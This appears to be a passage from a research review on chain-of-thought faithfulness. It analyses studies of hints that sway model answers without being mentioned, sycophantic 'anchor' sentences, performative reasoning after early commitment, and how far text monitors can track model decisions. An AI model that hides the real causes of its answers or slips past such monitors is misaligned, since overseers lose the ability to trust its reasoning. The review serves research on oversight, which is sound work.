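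A larger monitor might not do better, however. In *Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning*, Paul B, Macar and colleagues (2025) informally asked other models to find the flaw in reasoning written under a misleading hint. A much smaller model found none. Even leading models often agreed with the flawed reasoning, although they could easily answer the question on its own. But Paul B and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on word frequencies, and it distinguished chains of thought written with a hint from those written without one with 65–75% accuracy. That task differs from separating motivated from aligned replies, but the result shows that a trained classifier can find traces of a hint in wording that looks innocent.

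The labels are also weak because they rest on a single run without the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin had the models pick the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt always gave the same reply. Suppose a model sampled many times would answer A 55% of the time and B 45% of the time. The single run might produce A, and every later B that agreed with a hint would then count as motivated, even though B was nearly as likely without the hint. If the researchers had sampled both runs at random and the hint had no effect, about 25% of the pairs (0.55 × 0.45) would still look like a switch from A to B.

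Always picking the most probable token removes this randomness, but when the top answers are almost equally likely, any change to the prompt can still change which one the model gives. Replacing the hint with an irrelevant sentence would show how often that happens. Such cases could also inflate the probe's score. If a model's uncertainty can be detected in its activations, a probe can learn that uncertain cases are often labeled "motivated", whether or not the hint had much effect on the answer.

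### Where the hint can be read

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify which option the hint had suggested. At the end of the reasoning, these probes were right more than 86% of the time for Qwen and Gemma in every setting. They were less accurate for Llama, but still well above chance. The probes worked even when the model's final answer differed from the hint, so they weren't simply detecting the answer the model was about to give.

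For Qwen on MMLU with the expert hint, the researchers measured this accuracy at different points in the reasoning. At layer 20 it was 0.99 at the start, fell close to the chance level of 0.25 in the middle, and rose to 0.95 at the end. They suggest that the model re-engages with the hint as it approaches its final answer.

The hint may still matter in the middle, where the curve dips. Attention can retrieve information from the prompt at any later position, so the residual stream doesn't have to carry the hint through every token. Probing is also harder in the middle, where one reply may be at a comma and another partway through a formula, than at the start and end, where all the replies are at similar points. The curve fits a model that uses the hint only at the beginning and end, but also one that uses it briefly at many points in between.

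### Many small nudges

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a hint often influences a model's answer gradually. As the model writes, it makes many small choices, such as which fact to recall, how to phrase it and whether to reconsider. On their account, the hint slightly biases these choices, and the answer emerges from the biased text. This differs from what the term "rationalisation" suggests, which is that the model settles on the hinted answer and then writes a case for it.

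The researchers tested this on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, using MMLU questions and a hint that a professor favoured a wrong option. The model answered each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it. The researchers kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of answers matching it by at least 10 percentage points. Repeated runs give a better estimate than a single run of how the model would have answered without the hint. If the share rises from 10% to 30%, for example, about a third of the hinted answers would have occurred anyway, assuming the hint never pushes the model away from that option.

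For each question, Macar and colleagues chose one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They copied its first sentence into a prompt that contained the question but no hint, and had the model continue from there 100 times. Then they repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The share of continuations that reached the hinted answer usually rose gradually as they copied more sentences, instead of jumping at one sentence. The word "Wait", which this model often writes when it begins to reconsider, appeared 30% less often when there was a hint.

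Small biases in individual statements can add up to a large effect on the answer. Suppose a reply contains 15 statements, each for or against the hinted option, and the majority decides the answer. If each statement has a 40% chance of favouring the hinted option, that option is chosen 21% of the time. If a hint raises the chance to 50%, the option is chosen half the time, though no single statement would look unusual.

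Paul B and colleagues considered whether the hint works only by making the model less likely to correct questionable statements. They found that the hint did affect error correction, but they had no evidence that this explained its whole effect. The hint also seemed to influence which new statements the model made.

They think a model writes down intermediate results, recalls facts and checks earlier steps because this helps it reach correct answers. It leaves out that a professor favours B because repeating this usually helps with none of those tasks. The professor's opinion comes up more naturally when the model is reconsidering its answer. On this view, most omissions are not attempts to hide anything. In the post's comments, one reader doubted that this was the only cause, because models tend to write what sounds plausible even when something else would be more productive.

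Findings by Cornish and Rogers, cited by Young, fit this explanation. On logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A helpful hint may give the model less to discuss than one that conflicts with its own working. Tests with misleading hints could therefore overestimate how often models mention the help they receive.

Hidden influences can work the same way without a planted hint. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview applicants for a mid-level IT job, using the same résumé under names that suggested different genders and ethnicities. As Paul B and colleagues describe it, the name affected how often the model wrote that an applicant was too senior for the role, and whether it then added that seniority could be an advantage. These remarks changed the decision. Each one looks like an ordinary judgment about a résumé,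 so the bias is visible only across many replies.

### Was the answer already fixed?

The copying experiment, like Zaman and Srivastava's swapping of hinted and unhinted reasoning, shows that the text itself influences the answer, rather than only describing a decision made elsewhere. But the gradual rise doesn't prove that the answer was still open while the model was writing. The same rise could appear if the model had settled on its answer from the start, because it would still write out its arguments one at a time, and half of them would be less persuasive than all of them. The experiment measures how persuasive the text is to a model that hasn't seen the hint, not how committed the model that wrote it already was.

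The early probes don't settle the question either. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that a model may commit to the hinted answer first and then justify it. A probe that works before any reasoning exists seems to support this, but it could predict the answer even if the model hasn't decided yet. If a model is unsure about a question, even mild pressure may change its answer, and a probe could detect this uncertainty in the activations at the end of the prompt. With an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82, there are also many replies the probe can't classify.

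Zaman and Srivastava found that whether a hint affects the answer mainly directly or through the written reasoning may depend on the kind of hint. When a metadata tag contained the answer, the hint's direct effect was generally larger than its effect through the written reasoning. When black squares marked the correct option in a series of worked examples and the suggested option in the question itself, the effect through the written reasoning was larger. They infer that a plainly stated answer encourages the model to justify it afterwards, while a subtler cue affects the reasoning itself. If so, both accounts could be right about different hints, though none of the three models tested was a reasoning model.

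The two accounts have different implications for safety. Paul B and colleagues point out that a silent nudge requires the model to detect, within one forward pass, that a sentence favours the outcome. A complicated plan would require written reasoning, which a monitor could read. Hidden nudges should therefore produce biased advice more easily than they produce elaborate schemes. They concede that biased advice could still do a lot of harm if a model gave it on many decisions.

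### Incomplete or unfaithful?

In Zaman and Srivastava's experiments, at least 80% of the replies that switched to the hinted answer didn't mention the hint, whatever the model, task or type of hint. They think many such texts are merely incomplete. A forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, similarly points out that people's explanations omit many of the factors behind a decision.

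To tell incompleteness from unfaithfulness, Zaman and Srivastava gave the models more than one chance to mention the hint. They generated 128 replies per question and kept the $n$ replies that switched to the hinted answer, of which $c$ mentioned the hint. The chance that at least one of $k$ replies drawn from the $n$ mentions it is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which they average over questions. They expected this figure to rise with $k$ if the texts were merely incomplete, and to stay flat if they were unfaithful. With the professor hint, it came close to 0.9 at $k = 16$ for Gemma-3-4B but stayed below 0.5 for two Llama models. With the metadata tag and the black squares, extra attempts made little difference.

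The measure rises with the number of replies sampled whenever a model mentions the hint some of the time. If 10 of 100 replies mention it, faithful@1 is 0.10 and faithful@16 is 0.84, although the other 90 replies still don't mention it. A high score shows that the model can mention the hint, which is useful to someone who samples many replies but not to someone who reads only one. A lack of space also can't explain Chen and colleagues' finding that the texts that didn't mention the hint were longer.

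Zaman and Srivastava base a second argument on a test that makes the model forget one reasoning step. The test adjusts the model's parameters until that step becomes less likely, then has the model answer without a chain of thought. If the answer changes, the step was connected to something the model relied on. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the texts they could examine contained such a step, although none mentioned the hint. Gemma's rates were lower. The test is lenient because a text passes if it contains just one such step.

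Barez and colleagues accept that tests based on whether the reasoning mentions a hint can overstate unfaithfulness, but they reply that any notable amount of it remains a dangerous risk. A hint is also more than a minor influence if removing it would have changed the answer. If a reply is correctly labeled as motivated but omits the hint, it leaves out a decisive cause that the reader would want to know about, even in a short explanation.

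### Finding the moment of agreement

If a hint affects the answer through the written reasoning, researchers should be able to find the sentences that transmit its influence. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) looked for sentences that commit a model to a user's wrong answer. The study tested four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on school science questions that each model could usually answer correctly. A bare suggestion rarely changed the answers, so every question came at the end of a longer conversation in which the user expressed doubt or described a personal stake.

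For each sentence, the model completed the reasoning 20 times from just before it and 20 times from just after it. A sentence counted as a *sycophantic anchor* if it lowered the share of correct answers by at least 50 percentage points. In one conversation, a user whose grandmother's village had been destroyed by a tsunami suggested a wrong answer about tectonic plate boundaries. The model at first favoured the correct option, but in its fifth sentence it referred to the tsunami and leaned towards the user's answer, and the log-odds of the correct option fell from +5.4 to −2.4.

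In a detailed analysis of one of the models, 87% of the replies that agreed with the user contained a sentence with such a large effect, compared with 13% of the correct replies. These sentences were most common between 5% and 15% of the way through the text. About 41% of them gave plausible but false reasons, and another 22% treated the user's suggestion as a requirement for the answer.

Duszenko counted 1,462 sycophantic anchors in 101 replies that agreed with the user, or more than 14 per reply. This is puzzling because the share of correct answers can't fall by 50 points more than twice in one reply unless it recovers in between. If the count follows the stated definition, the likely answer must have changed back and forth many times, and few of these sentences can have permanently committed the model to an answer.

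Duszenko also trained linear probes to recognise anchors from activations. The first two columns of figures below compare a probe at the end of the prompt with one at the anchor. The last two come from a separate test, which included sentences with effects as small as 20 points and compared a probe with a classifier that used only word frequencies. All figures are accuracies, and guessing would give 50%.

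| Model | End of the prompt, % | At the anchor, % | Probe, separate test, % | Word frequencies, separate test, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.1 | 72.9 | 91.9 | 76.7 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 66.7 | 78.4 | 67.2 | 75.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.2 | 74.1 | 74.0 | 74.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 68.3 | 76.8 | 75.2 | 72.3 |

Duszenko takes the probe's low accuracy at the end of the prompt as proof that the prompt doesn't determine the agreement in advance. This interpretation fits the Llama model best. For the smallest Qwen model, the probe's accuracy was already 68.3% before the reasoning began and rose only 8.5 points by the anchor. Duszenko's results don't contradict Mirtaheri and Belkin's early predictions, since Mirtaheri and Belkin had far more training examples and a more flexible probe.

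Comparing the probe with a very crude text classifier, based on word frequencies, helps show whether probes beat readers. The probe did far better for Llama, about equally well for the two Qwen models and clearly worse for Falcon. Duszenko suggests that Falcon, which combines a transformer with another type of network, stores the relevant information in parts that the probe didn't examine. Because the crude classifier matched or beat the probe on three of the four models, it matters more that Mirtaheri and Belkin's study didn't include a comparison with a text classifier trained on their labels.

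Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MONICA*, found that agreement with the user usually shows in only a few sentences scattered through the reasoning. The activations of whole replies with and without such agreement were hard to tell apart, but shorter segments separated more clearly. Their system therefore computes a *sycophantic drift score* at regular intervals while the model is still writing:

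$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the average activation vector over the last few tokens of a segment, and a linear probe learns $w$ and $b$ from 2,000 examples with sycophantic passages and 2,000 without. On test examples built the same way, probes in the middle and later layers of Qwen3-4B were right more than 80% of the time. When the score passes a threshold, the system adjusts the activations to make agreement less likely.

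This correction had mixed results. With a user's suggestion on MMLU, the models answered correctly 42.7% of the time, compared with 37.9% when they reviewed their own answers instead. They gave the suggested wrong answer about as often in both cases (34.2% and 33.8%). The training examples also include open statements such as "The user says C, so I will go with C", which any attentive reader would notice. A probe that detects such sentences may not detect a hint that the text never mentions. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) cites more recent work by Occhipinti and colleagues, who use probes to find the specific passages that a hint has made unfaithful.

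Duszenko found sudden drops where Macar and colleagues found gradual drift, possibly because the two studies used different texts. Macar and colleagues used only reasoning that never mentioned the hint, and they removed the hint before the model continued. In Duszenko's conversations the suggestion stayed in the prompt, and the word "user" was ten times as common in sycophantic anchors as in sentences that committed the model to the correct answer. A model may shift toward the suggested answer within a sentence when it openly discusses what the user wants, but shift gradually, through many smaller choices, when it never mentions the hint. Nobody has yet tested both kinds of text on the same model and questions.

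## Easy and hard problems: when the answer is settled before the text says so

Before a model wrote any reasoning, Mirtaheri and Belkin could predict with moderate success whether it would adopt a hinted answer. Their result doesn't establish whether the model had already decided, and the same question arises when there is no hint. A model may write several hundred words about a question it could have answered at once. Whether its written reasoning helps it reach the answer seems to depend on how hard the question is for that model.

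*Early commitment* means that a model's final answer is fixed internally before it appears in the text. *Performative reasoning* is text written after that point that reads as if the question were still open. It lacks correspondence because it describes a decision process that is no longer happening in the network.

### Readable, preferred and settled

If a probe can read the final answer from the activations early on, the activations contain that information, but the model might still give a different answer if asked at that point. Even if it gives the same answer, later reasoning may change it. Dalton therefore recommends comparing the probe's reading with the answer the model gives when asked directly, and checking whether that answer stays the same through the rest of the reasoning. In Dalton's tests on written addition, the model's direct answer usually didn't become consistently correct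 until near the end of the reasoning.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, offer an exact definition for yes/no questions. At each token $t$ of a reply, they calculate how probable the model finds each of the two answers as a continuation, and take the log-odds:

$$\delta_t = \ln P_t(\text{yes}) - \ln P_t(\text{no})$$

A value of 2 means that "yes" has about 88% of the probability the two answers share. The *commitment time* is the first token at which the model favours its eventual answer by at least 2 and doesn't switch again before that answer appears. The *lead* is the number of tokens from there to the answer. Here is an invented example:

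| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\delta_t$ | 0.5 | 2.4 | −0.3 | 2.1 | 3.0 | "yes" appears |

The commitment time is token 4 and the lead is 2. The preference was stronger at token 2 but didn't last. Nobody could have known that at token 2, so we can only establish commitment in this sense afterwards.

Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even. The model had to write a few lines and put its verdict last. On average, its preference settled 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict, which itself came after 37 to 54 tokens. This gap was longest when the model had to say which of two sums was larger. On that task, the preference typically settled within the first few tokens, but only 84% of the answers were correct, compared with 100% on the other tasks.

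A lead doesn't prove that the text is performative either. Once a model has written that four numbers add up to 24, any reader can tell that the sum is even before the model says so.

### Three readings of the same reasoning

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the best-known study of performative reasoning, compares what can be read from inside a model with what a reader could infer from its text. The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, on two sets of four-option questions: MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions, and the harder GPQA-Diamond. At many points in each reply, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways.

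- An *attention probe* reads the activations at all positions up to that point. It learns which positions to give the most weight and predicts the answer from the weighted mixture.
- *Forced answering* cuts the reasoning off and starts the answer for the model, which only has to supply a letter.
- A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the reasoning so far and judges which option the model is leaning towards. It may reply "N/A" if the text gives no direction.

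One MMLU question asks what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe was more than 90% confident in option B before R1 had written a word. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

This was typical of MMLU. The probe and forced answering did far better than chance from the start, while the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved at similar rates.

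Boppana and colleagues summarise the difference by comparing slopes. They measure how fast the accuracy of each method rises as the reasoning gets longer, and take the gap between the internal method and the monitor. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 85% to 97% over the whole text, and the monitor's from 45% to 97%. The slopes are then 0.12 and 0.52, and the gap is 0.40. These are the real gaps:

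| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answering and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On the harder questions, the gap almost vanishes for R1 but falls by only about half for GPT-OSS, so only R1 shows a sharp contrast between easy and hard questions.

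A gap near zero shows that the probe and the monitor improve at the same rate, but they may not be equally accurate. A probe that stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout would still score zero, even though the text would leave out information the probe could detect. On GPQA-Diamond, the internal methods did stay somewhat ahead.

### How good is the evidence for early answers?

The researchers told the monitor to infer the answer only from the wording, without solving the question, and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. The probe always had to name an option. Some of the monitor's delay therefore comes from these instructions, and the size of the gap between monitor and probe depends on how the researchers phrased them. This matters little for a question like the one about the New World Order, where the text leaves all four options open.

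The probe might also compute the answer itself from facts in the activations. Boppana and colleagues trained a probe of the same design on random labels, found that it did no better than chance, and concluded that the real probe only reads out what the model has computed. This control is weaker than they suggest. Random labels contain no pattern to learn, so a probe trained on them would fail whether or not the real probe computes part of the answer. Forced answering is better evidence because it needs no training and the answer comes from the model.

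The researchers trained their probes on MMLU and applied them unchanged to GPQA-Diamond, so the probes might have decoded GPQA answers late only because they transferred badly. But poor transfer can't explain why forced answers also improved gradually.

An ordinary linear probe, which sees the activations at one position, averaged 32% accuracy on R1's MMLU replies, compared with 88% for the attention probe. The model apparently stores the answer at some token positions but not at others.

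The two question sets differ in more than difficulty, since MMLU mostly tests recall while GPQA-Diamond usually requires several steps of reasoning. Comparing models of different sizes on the same questions avoids this problem. Boppana and colleagues tested four smaller models trained on R1's output. Averaged over all points in the reasoning, the best probe predicted the final MMLU answer with 55% accuracy for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 64% for 7 billion, 72% for 14 billion and 73% for 32 billion. The probe could barely predict the smallest model's answer at the start, and improved mostly in the second half. The gap between probe and monitor was also smaller for smaller models, especially early on.

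This fits the idea that what matters is how hard a problem is for the particular model, and agrees with Lanham and colleagues' finding that larger models depended less on their written reasoning. But many of the probes for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models failed completely, perhaps because their training was unstable, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) looked for early answers in the 7-billion-parameter model, following the original procedure as closely as resources allowed, but did not find them. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, its probe identified the final letter 29.4% of the time, which was not reliably better than the 26.7% from always naming the most common letter. Near the end, the probe reached 91.5%. The paper does not present this as a contradiction of the original study. The replication covered only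 the 670 of 1,000 replies that finished within 4,096 tokens, and its results do not extend to the full-size R1, where the early answers were clearest.

In the same experiment, just before the model first mentioned an option it would not finally choose, the probe's output matched that option 79% of the time and the final answer only 30% of the time. The activations mostly encoded the letter the model was about to write. When a text keeps returning to the option the model eventually chooses, a probe that detects the next letter will therefore appear to detect the decision.

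### Backtracking

If models wrote "Wait" or "Let me reconsider" as often when their answers were already fixed as when they were not, these phrases would be pure performance. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor mark every point where R1 backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation. They then separated the MMLU replies in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout.

215 of R1's 522 replies and 124 of GPT-OSS's 514 met this strict condition, so even on easy questions, most replies showed some internal uncertainty. R1 changed course 0.020 times per step in the confident replies and 0.045 times in the others. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096.

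In a reply of 50 steps, R1 would change course about once if the probe was confident throughout and a little more than twice if it wasn't. These figures support a weaker claim than the one in the paper's abstract, which describes such moments as occurring "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts. A reader can learn only a little about the model's uncertainty from one "Wait".

The timing is even less clear. On MMLU, R1 was twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps of a shift in the probe as at other times, but this did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. The results also changed substantially with the length of the window.

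One reply shows that a change of answer can be genuine. R1 was asked what a line of Python code would print. As it discussed the choices, the probe's confidence in one option rose to 90%, which looked like commitment. At step 38, R1 identified a difference between two versions of Python, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another option.

### Stopping early

If the rest of the text no longer affects the answer, the model should be able to stop there and save computation. Boppana and colleagues stopped the reasoning as soon as the probe was confident enough and took the probe's choice as the answer. Their published figures for the savings differ, and Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, a shorter account of the same research, gives another set.

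| Where the figures appear | Tokens saved, MMLU-Redux | Tokens saved, GPQA-Diamond | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract of the paper | up to 80% | up to 30% | "similar" |
| Body of the paper, R1 | 68% | 50% | 97% on both |
| Goodfire, R1 | 67.7% | 33.4% | 96.7% and 100.8% |

The figures probably differ largely because they use different confidence thresholds. The 68% figure in the body of the paper uses a threshold of 95%, while the 50% figure on GPQA-Diamond uses 80%. A single figure is therefore not very informative, though savings are larger on the easier questions in every version.

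Keeping 96.7% of the accuracy means a net loss of about three in every hundred correct answers, so the later text still improved some answers on MMLU. Goodfire points out that a model trained only to be correct may do well to continue even when it is confident. At 95% confidence, one answer in twenty is wrong, and further reasoning may catch the error. "Performative" here describes a mismatch between the text and the model's internal state and doesn't imply an intention to deceive.

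A simple explanation for the mismatch is that training rewards the model for correct answers, not for stating early that it is already confident.

### A count of mismatched steps

A later study seems to reverse the pattern, with the text tracking the model worst where it helps most. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven sets of problems. They divided each chain of thought into steps. At the end of each step, they used the logit lens to read the probability $p_t$ of the correct answer, and checked whether that answer had appeared in the text so far ($c_t = 1$) or not ($c_t = 0$). For a reply with $T$ steps, the agreement is

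$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\mathbf{1}[p_t > 0.3] = c_t\,\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. On average, the internal reading and the text agreed on 61.9% of steps.

This number measures something different from the slope gap.

| | Boppana and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Answer they look for | The model's own final answer | The correct answer |
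| Internal reading | Trained probe or forced answer | Logit lens, with a threshold of 0.3 |
| Reading of the text | A monitor judges where it is leaning | Whether the answer has appeared in it |
| Result | Difference between two rates of improvement | Share of steps on which two yes/no readings match |

Suppose a chain has ten steps, the internal probability passes 0.3 at step 4, and the text first states the answer at step 8. The two readings differ on steps 4 to 7, so the agreement is 60%. If the answer instead appears in the text at step 4, perhaps because the model is listing the options, and the internal probability passes 0.3 only at step 8, the agreement is again 60%, although the model didn't settle on the answer early. If the model settles on a wrong answer, this measure doesn't detect it.

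Some of the scores also look like artefacts. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, agreement was 89.5% for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, 19.3% with 14 billion and 89.7% with 32 billion. A difference in how the models format their answers seems more likely than a change in reasoning that appears only in the 14-billion model, though the study doesn't test this.

### Do answers never change in "confabulated" steps?

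Li and colleagues sorted the mismatches into overlapping types. The largest, confabulated steps, made up 58.0% of the 168,302 cases they detected. They describe these as steps written after the model has committed to its answer, but their criterion requires only that the two readings differ and that the probability of the correct answer change by less than 0.02 from one step to the next. The probability doesn't have to be high. In the example where the text lists the answer first, steps 4 to 7 would count as confabulated if the internal probability stayed flat near zero.

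About 85% of the confabulated steps came from replies in which the internal reading had not reached the answer two or more steps ahead of the text. In the largest Gemma model, the internal reading never got that far ahead because the model's design compresses the probabilities, yet all 5,880 of its mismatches counted as confabulated. Leaving Gemma out barely changes the overall share (56.5%), but that figure doesn't measure how many mismatches follow early commitment.

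To check whether the steps contribute to the answer, Li and colleagues examined 1,704 of them, fewer than 2% of the total. The probability of the correct answer averaged 0.85 in this sample. The model's favoured answer never changed during these steps, which the researchers call their key finding because real checking should sometimes change an answer.

The result follows largely from the definition. If an answer has a probability of 0.85 and the next step moves it by less than 0.02, it is still the most likely answer. If checking had overturned the answer, the probability would have moved much further, and the researchers would have put that step in a different category. The definition doesn't guarantee the result for a whole reply, because small changes could add up over many steps. Most of the changes were also far smaller than the definition allows, so the steps really were flat. But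 a study that selects flat steps can't show how often a model's checking changes its answer.

Editing the text gives better evidence. When the researchers replaced the words of a confabulated step with words from another reply, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. Doing the same to a neighbouring or random step lowered it by about 2 points. This supports the view that confabulated steps matter less than others, although no single step mattered much. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems, however, corrupting a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

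They also cut the reasoning at a confabulated step and had the model answer. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher than after a cut at a random step. But in each reply they had chosen the confabulated step at which the correct answer was most probable, so a cut there was bound to do well. Even so, cutting there did no better than cutting one or two steps away on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, or on GPQA-Diamond. It helped on easier puzzles and on MMLU-Pro. Boppana and colleagues found roughly the same division between easy and hard questions.

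### Is agreement lowest where reasoning helps most?

Li and colleagues compared agreement with the accuracy each model gained from written reasoning, across 35 combinations of model and problem set. The correlation was −0.42, so agreement tended to be lower where the reasoning helped more. If this held generally, the text would be less reliable for hard problems.

The correlation depends on a single dataset, ProsQA, in which the model has to find a path through a network of made-up categories such as "wumpus" and "impus". Without ProsQA, the correlation is +0.09, indistinguishable from zero. Li and colleagues regard ProsQA as the clearest case of the trade-off, because models score near zero without written reasoning and above 94% with it.

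Those scores make early commitment harder to believe, because models that could settle such answers at the start should do much better when asked for them directly. In one ProsQA reply, the logit lens gave the correct answer a probability above 0.8 from the first step, and the model then wrote more than 30 steps. But the lens shows which word the model is about to produce, and a text that traces paths between categories often mentions the correct one. The lens may have picked up the next word instead of a decision, as the probe did in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*.

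An intervention also supports this. When the researchers removed the direction for the answer word from the activations, the model in one case still wrote normal sentences but cut the ends off the made-up words, writing "wumpu" instead of "wumpus". The direction evidently helps the model write the word, but this doesn't show that the model chooses the answer there.

### Where the answer forms when writing is necessary

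The problems a model can't solve at once make a cleaner test of what written reasoning contributes. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, kept only these. They gave three open models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a Gemma 4 model) problems in mathematics, logic and science, and dropped every reply to a problem that the model also solved without reasoning. They then cut the remaining chains after each sentence and forced an answer. If $p_i$ is the model's confidence in the answer it gives after $i$ sentences, the *commitment boundary* is the sentence that raises it most:

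$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

If the confidence after successive sentences is 20%, 25%, 22%, 90% and 92%, the boundary is the fourth sentence, where the confidence rises most. Real chains often had one large rise like this. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

The text before the boundary seems to help the model reach its answer. In many chains the model held one or more confident but temporary answers before the final one, and these chains were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. Separate attempts at the same problem mostly passed through the same temporary answers, which suggests that these are regular stages in solving it.

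The researchers changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems, either before or after the boundary. When they changed 20% of the numbers, the model gave its original answer in 61% of cases if the changes came before the boundary and 95% if they came after. When they changed 50%, the figures were 27% and 72%.

The two conditions were not quite parallel. When the researchers altered the earlier text, they also removed everything after the boundary, so the model had no chance to recover. When they altered the later text, the model still had a clean solution earlier in the text. If changing half the later numbers alters more than a quarter of the answers, the later text does have some influence. Scalena and colleagues call it *epiphenomenal*, meaning that it accompanies the answer without influencing it, but they acknowledge that it might serve purposes their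 test can't detect.

Text after the boundary isn't necessarily performative in the sense of hiding a settled answer, because the boundary sentence may itself state the answer. It might be "So x = 7", followed by a page of checking. The checking may be redundant, but the reader sees the answer as soon as it is settled. It would help to know how often this happens. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect it on problems that need written reasoning: if someone cuts such a chain short, the remaining accuracy depends on how often the kept part already states the answer.

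Scalena and colleagues conclude that where the boundary falls depends more on the model than on task difficulty. Gemma usually reached it after 13–23% of its reasoning and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. This conflicts less with Boppana and colleagues than it appears to, because Scalena and colleagues excluded the easiest problems, those a model could solve at once. Among problems that need written reasoning, how a model tends to check its work may matter more than how hard the problem is. The savings from stopping early varied in the same way, and the paper again gives two headline figures, up to 55% in the abstract and up to 35% in the conclusion.

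### Must the text be faithful where the model needs it?

Many researchers hope that the text can be trusted at least on hard problems. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) expresses a version of this hope in its title. This is a weaker claim than that necessary text is faithful, because monitoring requires less than faithfulness. The stronger claim depends on several premises, some more secure than others.

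The distinction between easy and hard problems assumes that there are problems a model can't solve in one forward pass. Theory supports this well, because the number of layers limits how many dependent steps fit into one pass. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that writing out steps adds little if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input length, but lets the model solve more sequential problems if it grows in proportion to the length. These results concern whole classes of problems as inputs get longer. They don't establish whether a particular exam question is too hard for a particular model to answer in one pass, since the model may have memorized the answer.

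The argument also depends on the extra work passing through the written tokens, and the theory strongly supports this too. Later passes can use numbers computed at earlier positions, but those numbers come from lower layers, so they don't allow a longer sequence of steps. According to *Ceiling of a Task*, a chain that raises accuracy above what one pass can reach must consist of tokens that build on one another. The model therefore depends on the text and would not get the answer without it.

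Correspondence requires that the words mean what they appear to mean. The theorems don't establish this, because they concern only the number of tokens, and a chain in a private code would satisfy them. The evidence for ordinary meaning is empirical. Lanham and colleagues found that rewording the reasoning left accuracy about the same, and Kudo and colleagues found the value of each variable in the activations just as the text stated it. Both results could change with training.

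The weakest premise is that whatever a monitor is meant to detect must be part of the reasoning needed to reach the answer. A hint that influences the answer through many small nudges need not be part of that reasoning, so a model can need its chain of thought to reach the answer and still not mention in it what decided the answer. The models Chen and colleagues tested did mention hints less often on harder questions. The premise is more likely to hold for long plans.

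Finally, a chain can be necessary only up to its boundary, and the text after it can be padding. Scalena and colleagues studied only problems that needed the reasoning, and still found long stretches that barely affected the answer.

### Three ranges of difficulty

These results fit together better if difficulty is measured relative to the model, by what it can answer with and without writing out its reasoning. The following division is a synthesis of the studies, none of which set out to test it.

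| Range | How to recognise it | Likely role of the text | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer available at once | The model already gives its final answer, reliably, before any reasoning | A report or a check, often performative | Boppana and colleagues on MMLU-Redux |
| Answer reachable only by writing | The model fails without reasoning and succeeds with it | Working memory until the answer forms, then often redundant | Scalena and colleagues; Dalton; R1 on GPQA-Diamond |
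| Answer not reached | The model fails with or without reasoning | A failed attempt, or a justification for a guess | Mostly single cases |

A question can move from one row to another when the model changes. The full-size R1 may answer an MMLU question at once, while the smallest model in its family needs most of a page of reasoning. As models improve, more questions should move into the first row, so text that once served as working memory may become performative even though it looks the same.

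The three ranges apply to steps as well as to whole questions, so one reply can span all of them. When Claude 3.5 Haiku worked on the cosine of 23423, it had the limits of −1 and 1 available immediately, could multiply and round with the help of its own text, and could not compute the cosine itself.

The evidence for the first range is good for four-option recall questions and very large models. It is weak for smaller models, where a replication failed, and for open-ended questions. The evidence that the answer is readable and preferred early is also more convincing than the evidence that nothing could still change it.

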